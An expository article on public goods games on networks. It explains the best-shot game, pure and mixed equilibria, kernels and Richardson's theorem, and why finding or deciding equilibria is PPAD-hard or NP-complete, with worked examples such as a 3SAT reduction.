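# Computing equilibria in public goods games where each player buys or does not buy

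## What is the game, and what does it mean to solve it?

A public good is one that people can enjoy once somebody provides it, whether or not they helped pay for it. Clean air, open-source software and a neighbor's vaccination are standard examples. Each person wants the good but would rather somebody else paid for it, so economists model its provision as a game. In the simplest version on a network, each player either buys the good at a fixed price or doesn't, and the network determines who benefits from whose purchase. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, which is a pattern of purchases in which no player would gain by changing only their own decision. Economists have mostly studied what the equilibria look like. Computer scientists have studied how long it takes to find one, and have mostly found the problem hard when benefits run only one way between players.

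### Buying and borrowing

Suppose a tile cutter costs 60 euros and access to one is worth 100 euros to a household. Some of the neighbors would lend theirs if they had one. If any of those neighbors buys, the household does best to borrow, because it gains 100 euros instead of the 40 it would gain by buying its own. If none of them buys, the household does best to buy, because gaining 40 is better than gaining nothing. But the neighbors are making the same calculation, and some of them are counting on this household to buy.

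In the general model the players are the points of a network, and each has two actions, buy and abstain. Dividing every amount by the value of access makes access worth 1 and leaves a single number, the price p, which is 0.6 for the tile cutter. A player's predecessors are the players whose purchases benefit it. The payoffs, as Do Dinh and Hollender (2024), in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, define them, are these:

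| The player | Its predecessors | Payoff | With p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys | do anything | 1 − p | 0.4 |
| abstains | include at least one buyer | 1 | 1 |
| abstains | include no buyer | 0 | 0 |

A household that owns a cutter or can borrow one from a friend gains nothing from a second. The game is usually called the best-shot game because only the best contribution available to a household counts. Each purchase benefits only the buyer and the buyer's friends, because households don't lend out cutters they have borrowed.

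The price p must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for the problem to be interesting. If p is above 1, a buyer's payoff is negative and an abstainer's never is, so nobody buys and there is nothing to compute. At exactly p = 1, a buyer gets 0, and so does an abstainer with nobody to borrow from, so that player is indifferent. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) exclude this value in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* because of such ties.

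### Who can borrow from whom

The modern economic idea of a public good goes back to Paul Samuelson, who set out a theory of "collective consumption goods" in 1954, as *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term "best-shot" for goods whose supply depends on the largest single contribution. His examples include missile defense, where one hit on the incoming missile protects everybody. He contrasted these with "weakest-link" goods such as a sea wall, which is only as good as its lowest stretch. In both Samuelson's and Hirshleifer's accounts, the good reaches the whole community. In 2007, Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton, whom Papadimitriou and Peng credit with starting the study of public goods on networks, introduced a model in which a contribution benefits only the contributor and its neighbors.

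Their networks are undirected, so if one player can use another's purchase, the reverse is also true. This suits neighbors with tile cutters, but some benefits go only one way. Papadimitriou and Peng give three examples as reasons to study directed networks, where each connection is an arc from a provider to a beneficiary. A city benefits from cleaner air in cities upwind of it, but not downwind. A colleague who passes your house on her way to work can give you a lift if she drives, but your car is no use to her. On Twitter and Instagram, followers see what an account posts, but its owner need not see their posts.

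An undirected link is equivalent to a pair of arcs in opposite directions, so undirected networks are a special case of directed networks. A guarantee for all directed networks therefore also holds for undirected ones, but a guarantee for undirected networks need not hold when some arcs run in only one direction.

### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

A pure equilibrium is a choice of buy or abstain for each player such that no single player gains by switching. In the best-shot game, this means that every buyer has no buying predecessor and every abstainer has at least one. Take two households, Ann's and Ben's, that would each lend to the other, at price p = 0.6. If both buy, either could raise its payoff from 0.4 to 1 by abstaining. If neither buys, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 0.4 by buying. There are therefore two pure equilibria, one where Ann buys and Ben borrows and one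 where Ben buys and Ann borrows. If only Ann lends, the only equilibrium is that she buys, because she has nobody to borrow from, and Ben borrows. These equilibria are the same for any price strictly between 0 and 1.

On an undirected network there is always a pure equilibrium, but on a directed one there may be none, which is a good reason to let players randomize. Write s_i for the probability that player i buys, with every player drawing independently of the rest. A mixed equilibrium is a list of such probabilities from which no single player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own. Let q_i be the probability that none of player i's predecessors buys. By independence, q_i is the product of (1 − s_j) over all the predecessors j. (With no predecessors at all, q_i is 1.) Buying pays 1 − p for certain, and abstaining pays 1 − q_i on average, so the advantage of buying is

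(1 − p) − (1 − q_i) = q_i − p.

A player buys for sure when q_i is above p, abstains for sure when q_i is below p, and randomizes only when the two are equal. The price does matter here. When Ann and Ben lend to each other and p = 0.6, they have a mixed equilibrium in which each buys with probability 0.4, since each then faces a 0.6 chance that the other abstains. Each expects a payoff of only 0.4, which is what a household gets by buying regardless of what its neighbor does, and with probability 0.36 neither buys a tile cutter.

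Satisfying such an equality exactly may take more digits than a computer can store, so much of the literature uses approximate equilibria, which have two definitions. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is within ε of the best it could get. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action that a player takes with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of that of the player's best action.

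Ben's choice shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose Ann always buys and Ben can borrow from her, again with p = 0.6. Ben's payoff is 1 if he abstains and 0.4 if he buys. If he buys with probability 0.1, his expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94. This is only 0.06 below the best possible, so he meets the condition for an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.1. He fails the stricter condition because he sometimes buys, which is 0.6 worse than abstaining. He would fail it with any positive probability of buying, however small.

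Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium, since an average of payoffs that are all within ε of the best is itself within ε of the best. The converse fails, as with Ben. So a proof that well-supported equilibria are hard to find doesn't by itself show the same for the looser kind at the same ε. (The labels in the literature are a trap: Papadimitriou and Peng write "ε-Nash" for the well-supported notion.)

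Hardness proofs often use the stricter definition because it restricts what players can do. As Do Dinh and Hollender observe, a player must buy for sure if q_i − p is above ε, must abstain for sure if it is below −ε, and may do anything in between. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, a player with one predecessor must buy if the predecessor's probability of buying is under 0.3 and must abstain if it is over 0.5. The player therefore acts as a switch with a dead zone in the middle, and such switches can be combined into circuits. The dead zone must not be too wide, though. At the same price with ε = 0.4, "nobody buys" is an equilibrium on every network, because no player could gain more than 0.4 by buying.

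### What Nash's theorem guarantees

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has a mixed equilibrium. So every network has one here, directed or not, at every price. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is pure or unique (Ann and Ben's game had three equilibria), and it gives no practical method for finding one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) attributes the lack of a method to Nash's proof, which is nonconstructive and relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem. That theorem says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

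The best-shot game always has a mixed equilibrium. The players' buying probabilities s_i form a point in a cube with one dimension per player. The map that sends each s_i to s_i + (q_i − p), cut off at 0 and 1, is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At that point each player either has q_i = p, or buys for sure with q_i at least p, or abstains for sure with q_i at most p. These are exactly the conditions for a mixed equilibrium.

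Applying the map repeatedly is an obvious algorithm, but it may never settle. For example, in a one-way ring of three households, 1 lends to 2, 2 lends to 3 and 3 lends to 1. If p = 0.6 and household 1 starts as the only buyer, household 3 is the only buyer after four applications of the map, and household 2 is the only buyer after eight. After twelve, the process returns to its starting point, so the cycle repeats forever. Yet the game has an equilibrium inside the cube, where each household buys with probability 0.4.

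### What counts as hard

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Such an algorithm runs in polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer. FP is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is an object. With 60 players, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps for n players needs 216,000 steps, which a computer can do in under a second. Trying every list of buy and abstain means checking 2^60 lists, which takes about 36 years at a billion lists a second, and adding one more player doubles that time.

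NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this network have a pure equilibrium?" is in NP because the evidence is the equilibrium itself, which a computer can check by looking once at each player's predecessors. Finding the evidence can be harder. Lance Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can verify a proposed group, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups.

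A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Fortnow puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. Because each translates into every other, a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. The question about pure equilibria on directed networks is NP-complete.

Mixed equilibria don't fit this scheme, because at least one always exists. Finding one is very probably not NP-hard. Suppose we could translate any logical formula into a network so that any approximate equilibrium of the network revealed whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The network for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be short, checkable evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every "no" answer to a problem in NP would then have such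 evidence, as every "yes" answer already does. This would mean that NP = co-NP, which few complexity theorists believe. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, draw the same conclusion about all search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. If these problems are hard, the explanation must be something other than NP-hardness.

The relevant complexity class for equilibria is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, involves following arcs through a network whose points are the 2^n strings of n bits, far too many to write out. Two small circuits describe the arcs, one computing a point's successor and the other its predecessor. An arc runs from x to y when the first circuit outputs y for x and the second outputs x for y. Each point therefore has at most one arc in and at most one arc out,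 so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The solver is given one point where a line starts and must find any other point where a line starts or stops, as *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (Csáji, 2026) formulates the task.

With n = 3 there are eight points. Suppose the arcs form a line 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a second line 001 → 100, and a loop between 010 and 111. Given the start 000, the correct answers are 110, 001 and 100. A correct answer always exists because the line from the given start must end somewhere. There are finitely many points, and a line that ran back into itself would give some point two incoming arcs. This argument doesn't provide a quick way to reach the end. Following the line works, but at n = 60 it can again take 36 years.

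PPAD is the class of search problems that have a solution for every input and can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it and any solution can be quickly converted back. It is PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD because of one proof of Brouwer's theorem. In this proof, we divide the cube into tiny cells, label each corner with a direction in which the map pushes it, and move from cell to cell through the faces with the right labels. This path is a line of the kind described above, and it ends at a cell where the map barely moves points.

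Daskalakis and colleagues proved the other direction, that finding equilibria in general games is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the same for games with only two players. These results don't show that the best-shot game is hard, because special cases are often easier. A hard instance of a general game can use any payoffs, but in the best-shot game every player faces the same price and the same rule, and only the arcs can vary. Papadimitriou and Peng proved separately that the best-shot game is PPAD-hard on directed networks.

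Randomization isn't essential to this sort of difficulty, either. Csáji proved in November 2026 that for one family of directed networks, where an older theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium, finding that equilibrium is PPAD-hard. (The paper speaks of kernels, which are pure equilibria with all the arcs reversed.)

### Are the hard problems really hard?

A hardness result shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in a class, such as NP or PPAD. It doesn't rule out a fast algorithm, because whether every problem in NP or PPAD has one is an open question.

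P versus NP was still open as of Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity on December 3, 2026, although some closely related questions had just been settled. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which says that certain NP-complete problems take exponential time. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, and Aaronson put the probability at 96%. If they are right, NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but possibly not much more, so "NP-complete" should no longer suggest "exponential".

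Nobody knows whether every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. If P = NP, then every search problem with easily checked solutions has one, including everything in PPAD. So a proof that some problem in PPAD has no fast algorithm would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for End-of-Line either, and Csáji's results of November 2026 still include the condition "unless PPAD ⊆ FP".

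The best evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. Under strong assumptions of the sort that support public-key encryption, PPAD contains problems that are hard on average, not just in contrived cases. In November 2026, Fleming and colleagues removed the need for such assumptions in an idealized setting where everyone, including the solver, can query the same random function. They constructed easily generated PPAD problems that any solver making polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of solving. Real computers have no such function and use hash functions in its place. It is still not known whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption could replace the random function.

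## When does a pure equilibrium exist?

On an undirected network, a single pass through the players is enough to find a pure equilibrium of the best-shot game. A directed network can lack one because of directed cycles (routes along the arcs from a player back to itself), particularly those of odd length.

### Undirected networks

A set of players is independent if no two of its members are linked. An independent set is maximal if every player outside it is linked to a member. On an undirected network, the sets of buyers in pure equilibria are exactly the maximal independent sets.

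A pattern of purchases is a pure equilibrium exactly when no buyer has a neighbor who buys and every player who does not buy has at least one neighbor who does. The first condition means that the buyers form an independent set. The second means that this set is maximal, because every player outside it is linked to a buyer and so cannot be added.

A greedy algorithm finds such a set. It goes through the players in any order and lets each one buy unless a neighbor has already bought. No two neighbors both buy, and because purchases are never reversed, every player who abstains has a neighbor who buys. The algorithm checks each link at most twice, so a network of 60 players, which has at most 1,770 links, needs at most 3,540 checks.

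The correspondence comes from Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 model, in which players choose how much to contribute. Each further unit that a player or its neighbors contribute is worth less to that player than the last. At some total e*, one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, so each player tops up its neighbors' contributions until the total reaches e*. Bramoullé and Kranton called an equilibrium specialized if every player contributes either e* or nothing, and showed that the contributors then form a maximal independent set. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour explain in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) that the best-shot game keeps only these two options.

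The divisible version also has other equilibria, such as two neighbors contributing e*/2 each. This one is fragile because if one neighbor gives slightly too much and both keep adjusting at the same time, the error passes back and forth and never dies away. Bramoullé and Kranton showed that on undirected networks only specialized equilibria can survive small disturbances. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialized equilibria also emerged more readily than other kinds in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's 2012 experiments.

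### One buyer or five

A maximal independent set need not be the largest one. In a star, where a center is linked to five leaves and the leaves are not linked to each other, the maximal independent sets are the center alone and the five leaves together. Everyone has access to the good either way, but at p = 0.6 the six players' payoffs add up to 5.4 if only the center buys and only 3 if the five leaves buy. The greedy algorithm finds the equilibrium with one buyer only if it starts with the center, which has a one in six chance of happening if the order is random.

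Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues (2016) proved in *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game* that every pure equilibrium of the game, even the expensive one, is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Abstainers already get the highest possible payoff, so none of them can start buying without losing. Any improvement would have to come from a buyer dropping out, but that buyer has no buying neighbor and would end up with nothing. In the star, for example, moving from five buyers to one makes the center worse off.

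Finding the equilibrium with the fewest buyers by listing all the equilibria may be impractical because there can be too many. A network of 20 separate triangles has 3^20 pure equilibria, about 3.5 billion, because any one of the three players in each triangle can be the buyer. No network of 60 players has more, since *Fast algorithms for min independent dominating set* (2009) gives a general limit of 3^(n/3) for n players.

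The problem is NP-hard. We can show this by building a game from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. The game has a triangle of three players for each variable, called "true", "false" and "spare". It also has one player for each clause, with links to the choices that would make the clause hold. For example, the player for "x or not-y or z" has links to x's "true" player, y's "false" player and z's "true" player.

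A spare player has links only inside its own triangle, so in every equilibrium each triangle has exactly one buyer. With n variables, an equilibrium therefore has at least n buyers, and it has exactly n only if no clause player buys. Each clause player must then have a buying neighbor, so the buyers in the triangles give an assignment that satisfies every clause. (If a spare player buys, its variable can take either value.) Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium with n buyers. A fast algorithm for finding the fewest buyers in any equilibrium would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

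Accepting an equilibrium with up to, say, ten times the minimum number of buyers doesn't make the problem easier. We can replace each clause player with many identical copies. If no assignment satisfies the formula, then in every equilibrium some clause's copies have no neighbor who buys, so they all have to buy.

The greedy algorithm easily finds an equilibrium because each player has an acceptable action whatever the earlier players have done, and nobody needs to revisit a decision. The number of buyers, however, depends on all these decisions together. *A Branch-and-Reduce Algorithm for Finding a Minimum Independent Dominating Set* (Gaspers and Liedloff, 2010) gives an exact algorithm for finding an equilibrium with the fewest buyers. It takes on the order of 1.3569^n steps, which is exponential but only about 90 million for 60 players.

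### Letting players switch

Players can also reach an equilibrium without anybody coordinating them. Suppose they start from any pattern of purchases and take turns, each switching if that raises its own payoff. On an undirected network this process always stops at a pure equilibrium. Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game*, proved this by showing that the game has a potential, a single number for the whole network that goes up whenever a player makes a profitable switch. One that works here is

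Φ = (number of buyers)/2 − (number of links between buyers).

A player starts buying only when no neighbor buys, which adds 1/2 to Φ. A player stops buying only when at least one neighbor buys. This subtracts 1/2 but removes at least one link between buyers, so Φ again rises by at least 1/2. Since Φ cannot exceed n/2, the switching must end, and it can end only when no player wants to switch.

Higher values of Φ aren't better for the players. If everyone in the star starts out buying, Φ is 3 − 5 = −2. If the center drops out first, the process stops at once with five buyers and Φ = 2.5. If the leaves drop out one by one, it stops with one buyer and Φ = 0.5. At an equilibrium, Φ is half the number of buyers, so the equilibrium with the highest Φ is the most expensive. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* that this kind of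 switching may miss the equilibrium that is best for the group.

If players take turns switching to their best response, they reach an equilibrium quickly. A player starts buying only when all its neighbors are abstaining. Its neighbors can then borrow from it and have no reason to buy, so it never has a reason to stop. Each player therefore switches at most twice, dropping out once and coming back once, and 60 players make at most 120 switches. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed Computing Theory* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) shows that two rounds are enough if everyone gets one turn per round. Players who respond simultaneously may never reach an equilibrium. For example, if Ann and Ben are neighbors and both buy, they will both abstain, then both buy again, and so on forever.

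The best outcome for the group may not be an equilibrium. If a link joins the centers of two five-leaf stars, purchases by the two centers serve all twelve players, but each center would rather borrow from the other. The cheapest equilibrium has six buyers, one center and the other center's five leaves, while two buyers were enough without the link. Bramoullé and Kranton also found that extra links can reduce welfare. Levit and colleagues propose payments between players as a remedy and show that these can stabilize an outcome with the highest total payoff. At p = 0.6, a center gains 0.6 by not buying, so its five leaves could keep it buying by paying it slightly more than 0.12 each, which is less than the 0.6 each leaf would otherwise lose.

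### Directed networks and kernels

In a pure equilibrium on a directed network, no arc joins two buyers, and every abstainer has an arc coming in from a buyer. Graph theorists have a name for almost the same thing. A kernel of a directed network is a set of points with no arcs between them such that every point outside has an arc going into the set. The arcs at an abstainer run the opposite way, so the buyers in a pure equilibrium are exactly a kernel of the network with all its arcs reversed. (Huang and colleagues draw arcs from beneficiary to provider, so they don't need the reversal.)

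John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined kernels for general directed networks in 1944, but *More on discrete convexity* (2023) traces the idea to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of the game of Nim. A simpler game of this kind shows the connection. Two people take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever can't move loses. A pile is losing for the player about to move if every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, and winning if some move leaves the opponent a losing one. The losing piles have 0, 3, 6 and so on counters, and they form a kernel when the arcs represent moves.

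We can replace the piles with households numbered 0 to 6, each of which can borrow from the two households just before it. Household 0 has nobody to borrow from, so it must buy. Households 1 and 2 can borrow from it, so they don't buy. Household 3 can borrow only from 1 and 2, which have nothing to lend, so it must buy. Then 4 and 5 don't buy, and 6 does. The buyers are households 0, 3 and 6, which correspond to the losing piles.

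This elimination procedure works on any directed network. Every player without predecessors must buy, and everyone with an arc from such a player must abstain. The procedure removes both groups and repeats. Removing the abstainers is safe because they never buy and so don't affect anyone else's choice. If the algorithm keeps a count of each player's remaining predecessors, it handles each arc only once.

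If a finite network has no directed cycle, the procedure never stalls, because some remaining player always lacks predecessors. Otherwise, one could walk backward from predecessor to predecessor until a player repeated, completing a cycle. Since every step is forced, the network has exactly one pure equilibrium. Players also reach it by switching one at a time, since players without predecessors settle first, and then those who depend only on them. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021) prove this for the divisible version of the game in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*.

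The result requires the network to be finite. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) describes an infinite counterexample, due to Yablo, that translates easily into the game. Suppose players 0, 1, 2 and so on can each borrow from everyone with a higher number. If player i buys in a pure equilibrium, then nobody after it buys, so player i + 1 has nobody to borrow from and should buy, a contradiction. If nobody buys, everyone wants to. So the game has no pure equilibrium, even though the network has no cycle.

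Elimination may still determine every player's choice on a network with cycles. Suppose A lends to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to B. Nobody lends to A, so A must buy and B abstains. Then C must buy and D abstains. This is a pure equilibrium, even though B, C and D form an odd cycle.

When elimination stops early, every remaining player has at least one remaining predecessor, so the remaining network contains a directed cycle. Huang and colleagues also set aside players with no remaining successors, who can decide last without affecting anyone else. Every player that remains then lies on a directed cycle or on a path from one cycle to another. The pure equilibria of the whole network correspond one to one with those of this remainder, which may have none, one or many.

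### Odd cycles and even cycles

The smallest network where elimination does not help and no pure equilibrium exists is the one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. At least one player must buy, because if nobody did, everybody would want to. If player 1 buys, player 2 borrows from player 1 and abstains, so player 3 has to buy. But player 3 lends to player 1, so player 1 would do better to abstain. The same contradiction follows if we start with player 2 or 3.

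In the ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, the same reasoning gives a consistent result. If player 1 buys, then 2 abstains, 3 buys and 4 abstains, so buying is player 1's best response. There are two pure equilibria, one where players 1 and 3 buy and one where players 2 and 4 buy. In an equilibrium on a ring of any length, each player buys exactly when its only predecessor abstains, so the actions must alternate all the way around. A ring therefore has two pure equilibria if its length is even and none if it is odd.

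The odd ring has no pure equilibrium because players cannot buy a fraction of the good. If players can contribute any amount, as in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, the ring of three has an equilibrium in which each contributes e*/2.

Bayer and colleagues use the ring of three to show that switching one at a time can go on forever. Player 1 starts as the only buyer. Player 3 has nobody to borrow from and buys, so player 1 stops buying. Player 2 then has to buy, which lets player 3 stop. Player 1 buys again, player 2 stops, and after six switches player 1 is again the only buyer. The potential argument fails because a one-way arc matters to only one of the two players it joins. When player 3 starts buying, the arc between players 3 and 1 joins two buyers, so Φ falls by 1/2, but this arc doesn't affect player 3's payoff because player 3 is the provider.

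In rings with an even number of players, players can also keep changing their choices forever, even though equilibria exist. In the ring of four, suppose again that only player 1 buys. Players 3 and 4 both want to buy. If player 3 moves first, the process stops. If player 4 moves first and player 1 then drops out, player 4 is the only buyer, one place further back in the ring. With an unlucky order of turns, this can repeat indefinitely.

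### Richardson's theorem

Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that every finite directed network without odd directed cycles has a kernel. Reversing the arcs doesn't change the length of any cycle, so every such network also has a pure equilibrium.

The proof is a version of elimination that determines the choices of a whole group of players at a time. A group is strongly connected if each member can be reached from every other by following the arcs. Every finite network contains a strongly connected group that cannot be enlarged and receives no arcs from outside. If this group is a single player, that player has no predecessors and buys.

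If the group is larger, we can pick a member u and sort the others by whether a route from u to them has an even or an odd number of arcs. All routes from u to a given player v have the same parity. Otherwise, we could take an even route and an odd route to v, add the same route back to u to each, and one of the two round trips would have odd length. A round trip that revisits players splits into directed cycles, and if its total length is odd, at least one of these cycles is odd, which contradicts the assumption.

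So every member is either even or odd, with u counted as even, and each arc inside the group connects an even member and an odd one. Let all the even members buy. Their predecessors are all odd and abstain, while each odd member has at least one even predecessor, which buys. Letting the odd members buy instead works equally well. Then remove the group and any outsiders who can borrow from its buyers, and repeat with the rest.

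Suppose players 1 to 4 form the ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, player 2 also lends to player 5, and players 5 and 6 lend to each other. Everyone has a predecessor, so ordinary elimination can't begin. Richardson's method starts with the ring, where either 2 and 4 buy or 1 and 3 buy. If 2 and 4 buy, player 5 borrows from 2, so 6 has to buy. If 1 and 3 buy, exactly one of 5 and 6 buys, and it can be either. The network therefore has three pure equilibria.

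Chen, Chen and Zang note in *A Polyhedral Description of Kernels* that the method runs in polynomial time. They also prove that finding the smallest kernel is NP-hard, even in a very restricted family of networks with no odd cycles and at most three arcs per player. Here too, finding the cheapest equilibrium is harder than finding an equilibrium.

If all directed cycles have odd length, there is at most one pure equilibrium. Combined with Richardson's theorem, this gives another proof that a network without cycles has exactly one.

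### Networks with odd cycles

A game with an odd cycle can still have a pure equilibrium, as the example with A, B, C and D showed. Two-way arcs can also make one possible. If player 2 in the ring of three can also lend to player 1, player 2 buys and the other two borrow from it. Huang and colleagues prove that making one-way arcs two-way never destroys a pure equilibrium. No arc joins two buyers in the equilibrium, so the change adds none between them, and players who don't buy can still borrow from the same buyers as before.

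Extra one-way arcs can also ensure that a pure equilibrium exists. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) quotes a theorem of Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara that extends Richardson's. In the game, this theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if every odd directed cycle has at least two extra arcs between its own players whose providers are next to each other on the cycle. For example, the ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 meets this condition if we add arcs from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 4 buy and the others borrow.

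Transitive networks, in which i lends to k whenever i lends to j and j lends to k, also have pure equilibria. For example, a treatment plant on a river helps every city downstream, so the uppermost city on each tributary builds one and the rest do not. Without two-way links, a transitive network has no cycles and its pure equilibrium is unique. With two-way links, there can be groups whose members all lend to each other and borrow from no one outside the group. Exactly one member of each such group buys, and transitivity ensures that every other player can borrow directly from one of these buyers. Any member of the group can be the buyer, but the number of buyers is the same in every pure equilibrium.

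*Public goods in directed networks* (López-Pintado, 2013) relates the equilibrium outcome to the distribution of the players' out-degrees (the number of arcs leaving each player). It does not look for conditions under which an equilibrium exists.

Large, dense random networks usually have a pure equilibrium. De la Vega proved in 1990 that if each possible arc is present independently with the same fixed probability, the chance of a kernel tends to 1 as the number of players grows. With 100 players and an arc probability of one half, there are about 5.7 pure equilibria on average, most of them with four or five buyers.

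But real social networks are typically sparse, and the theorem doesn't cover sparse networks. If players have one predecessor each on average, the network has about a 1.6% chance of containing a one-way ring of three players with no predecessors outside the ring, however large the network is. If it contains even one such ring, the whole network has no pure equilibrium.

If a network meets none of these conditions, one can still search for a pure equilibrium. Its buyers always form a maximal independent set of the undirected network obtained by making every arc two-way, so one only needs to list these sets and check whether each abstainer has an arc from a buyer. With 60 players, there are at most 3.5 billion such sets, compared with about a billion billion possible patterns of buying and abstaining. The number of sets still grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues report that nobody has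 found a tractable condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which is unsurprising because deciding whether a kernel exists is NP-complete.

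## How hard is it to tell whether a directed network has a pure equilibrium?

Deciding whether a directed network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. Huang and colleagues credit the result to Vašek Chvátal, who proved it in 1973 in terms of kernels. Papadimitriou and Peng gave a different, short proof in 2021, stated directly for the best-shot game. Most of their proof still works when players may want more than one unit of the good.

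Papadimitriou and Peng prove that the question is NP-hard by a reduction from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. In 3SAT, each clause of a logical formula has three literals (variables or their negations), such as "x or not-y or z", and the problem is to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. They turn any such formula into a network that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

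### Turning a formula into a network

The construction uses only the best-shot game's rule that a player buys exactly when none of its predecessors does. A player with a single predecessor therefore does the opposite of that predecessor.

For a variable x that occurs once in the formula, we take two players, "x" and "not-x", who lend to each other and can borrow from nobody else. Exactly one of them buys in any pure equilibrium, and it can be either one. We read the variable as true if "x" buys and false if "not-x" buys.

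A variable that occurs k times gets a path of 2k players, labeled "x", "not-x", "x", "not-x" and so on. The first two lend to each other, and from the second player on, each lends to the next. Each player on the path borrows from exactly one other, so buyers and non-buyers alternate, and all the copies of "x" do the same thing. Each occurrence of the variable has its own copy, so no player lends to more than three others. A single pair of players could also represent the value of x, but it would have to lend to every clause that mentions x.

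Each clause gets five more players. Player A can borrow from the three players who represent the clause's literals, and player B can borrow only from A. The other three form the one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, and player 1 can also borrow from B.

If the clause is true, at least one of its literals is true, so A has a buying predecessor and abstains, and B buys. If the clause is false, all three literals are false, so A buys and B abstains. When B abstains, player 1 can borrow only from player 3. A one-way ring of three has no pure equilibrium by itself, so the network has no pure equilibrium in which B abstains. When B buys, player 1 borrows from B, player 2 has to buy, and player 3 borrows from player 2.

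No arc runs from a clause's players back to the variables, so the clauses cannot affect which assignment the variable players pick. They can only rule out an equilibrium when the assignment does not satisfy them.

### One clause, true and false

The formula "x or not-y or z" has one clause and three variables, which gives a network of 11 players. The table shows what happens under two assignments that differ only in x.

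| Player | Can borrow from | x true, y true, z false | x false, y true, z false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | "not-x" | buys | abstains |
| "not-y" | "y" | abstains | abstains |
| "z" | "not-z" | abstains | abstains |
| A | "x", "not-y", "z" | abstains | buys |
| B | A | buys | abstains |
| 1 | B and 3 | abstains | no consistent choice |
| 2 | 1 | buys | no consistent choice |
| 3 | 2 | abstains | no consistent choice |

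The variable players' choices determine every other player's action, so the pure equilibria correspond one to one with the satisfying assignments. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy this clause, so the network has seven pure equilibria.

The network for a longer formula has 11 players per clause, six on the variables' paths and five for the clause itself. Three variables can form eight clauses, one for each combination of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the network for all eight, which has 88 players, has no pure equilibrium. If we leave out one clause, exactly one assignment satisfies the other seven. The network then has 77 players, and only one of the 2^77 patterns of buying and not buying is a pure equilibrium.

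The network is 11 times as large as the number of clauses, so a computer can write it down quickly, which completes the proof.

### How special are the hard networks?

Richardson's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium when there are no odd directed cycles, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even for networks with a single odd cycle. Papadimitriou and Peng's network has one odd ring per clause, and a small change leaves just one ring in total. In the changed network, all the clauses share a single player B, who can borrow from every clause's player A. B then buys exactly when no A does, which means that every clause is true, so one ring attached to B is enough. The only other cycles are the two-way pairs at the start of the variables' paths, and these are even.

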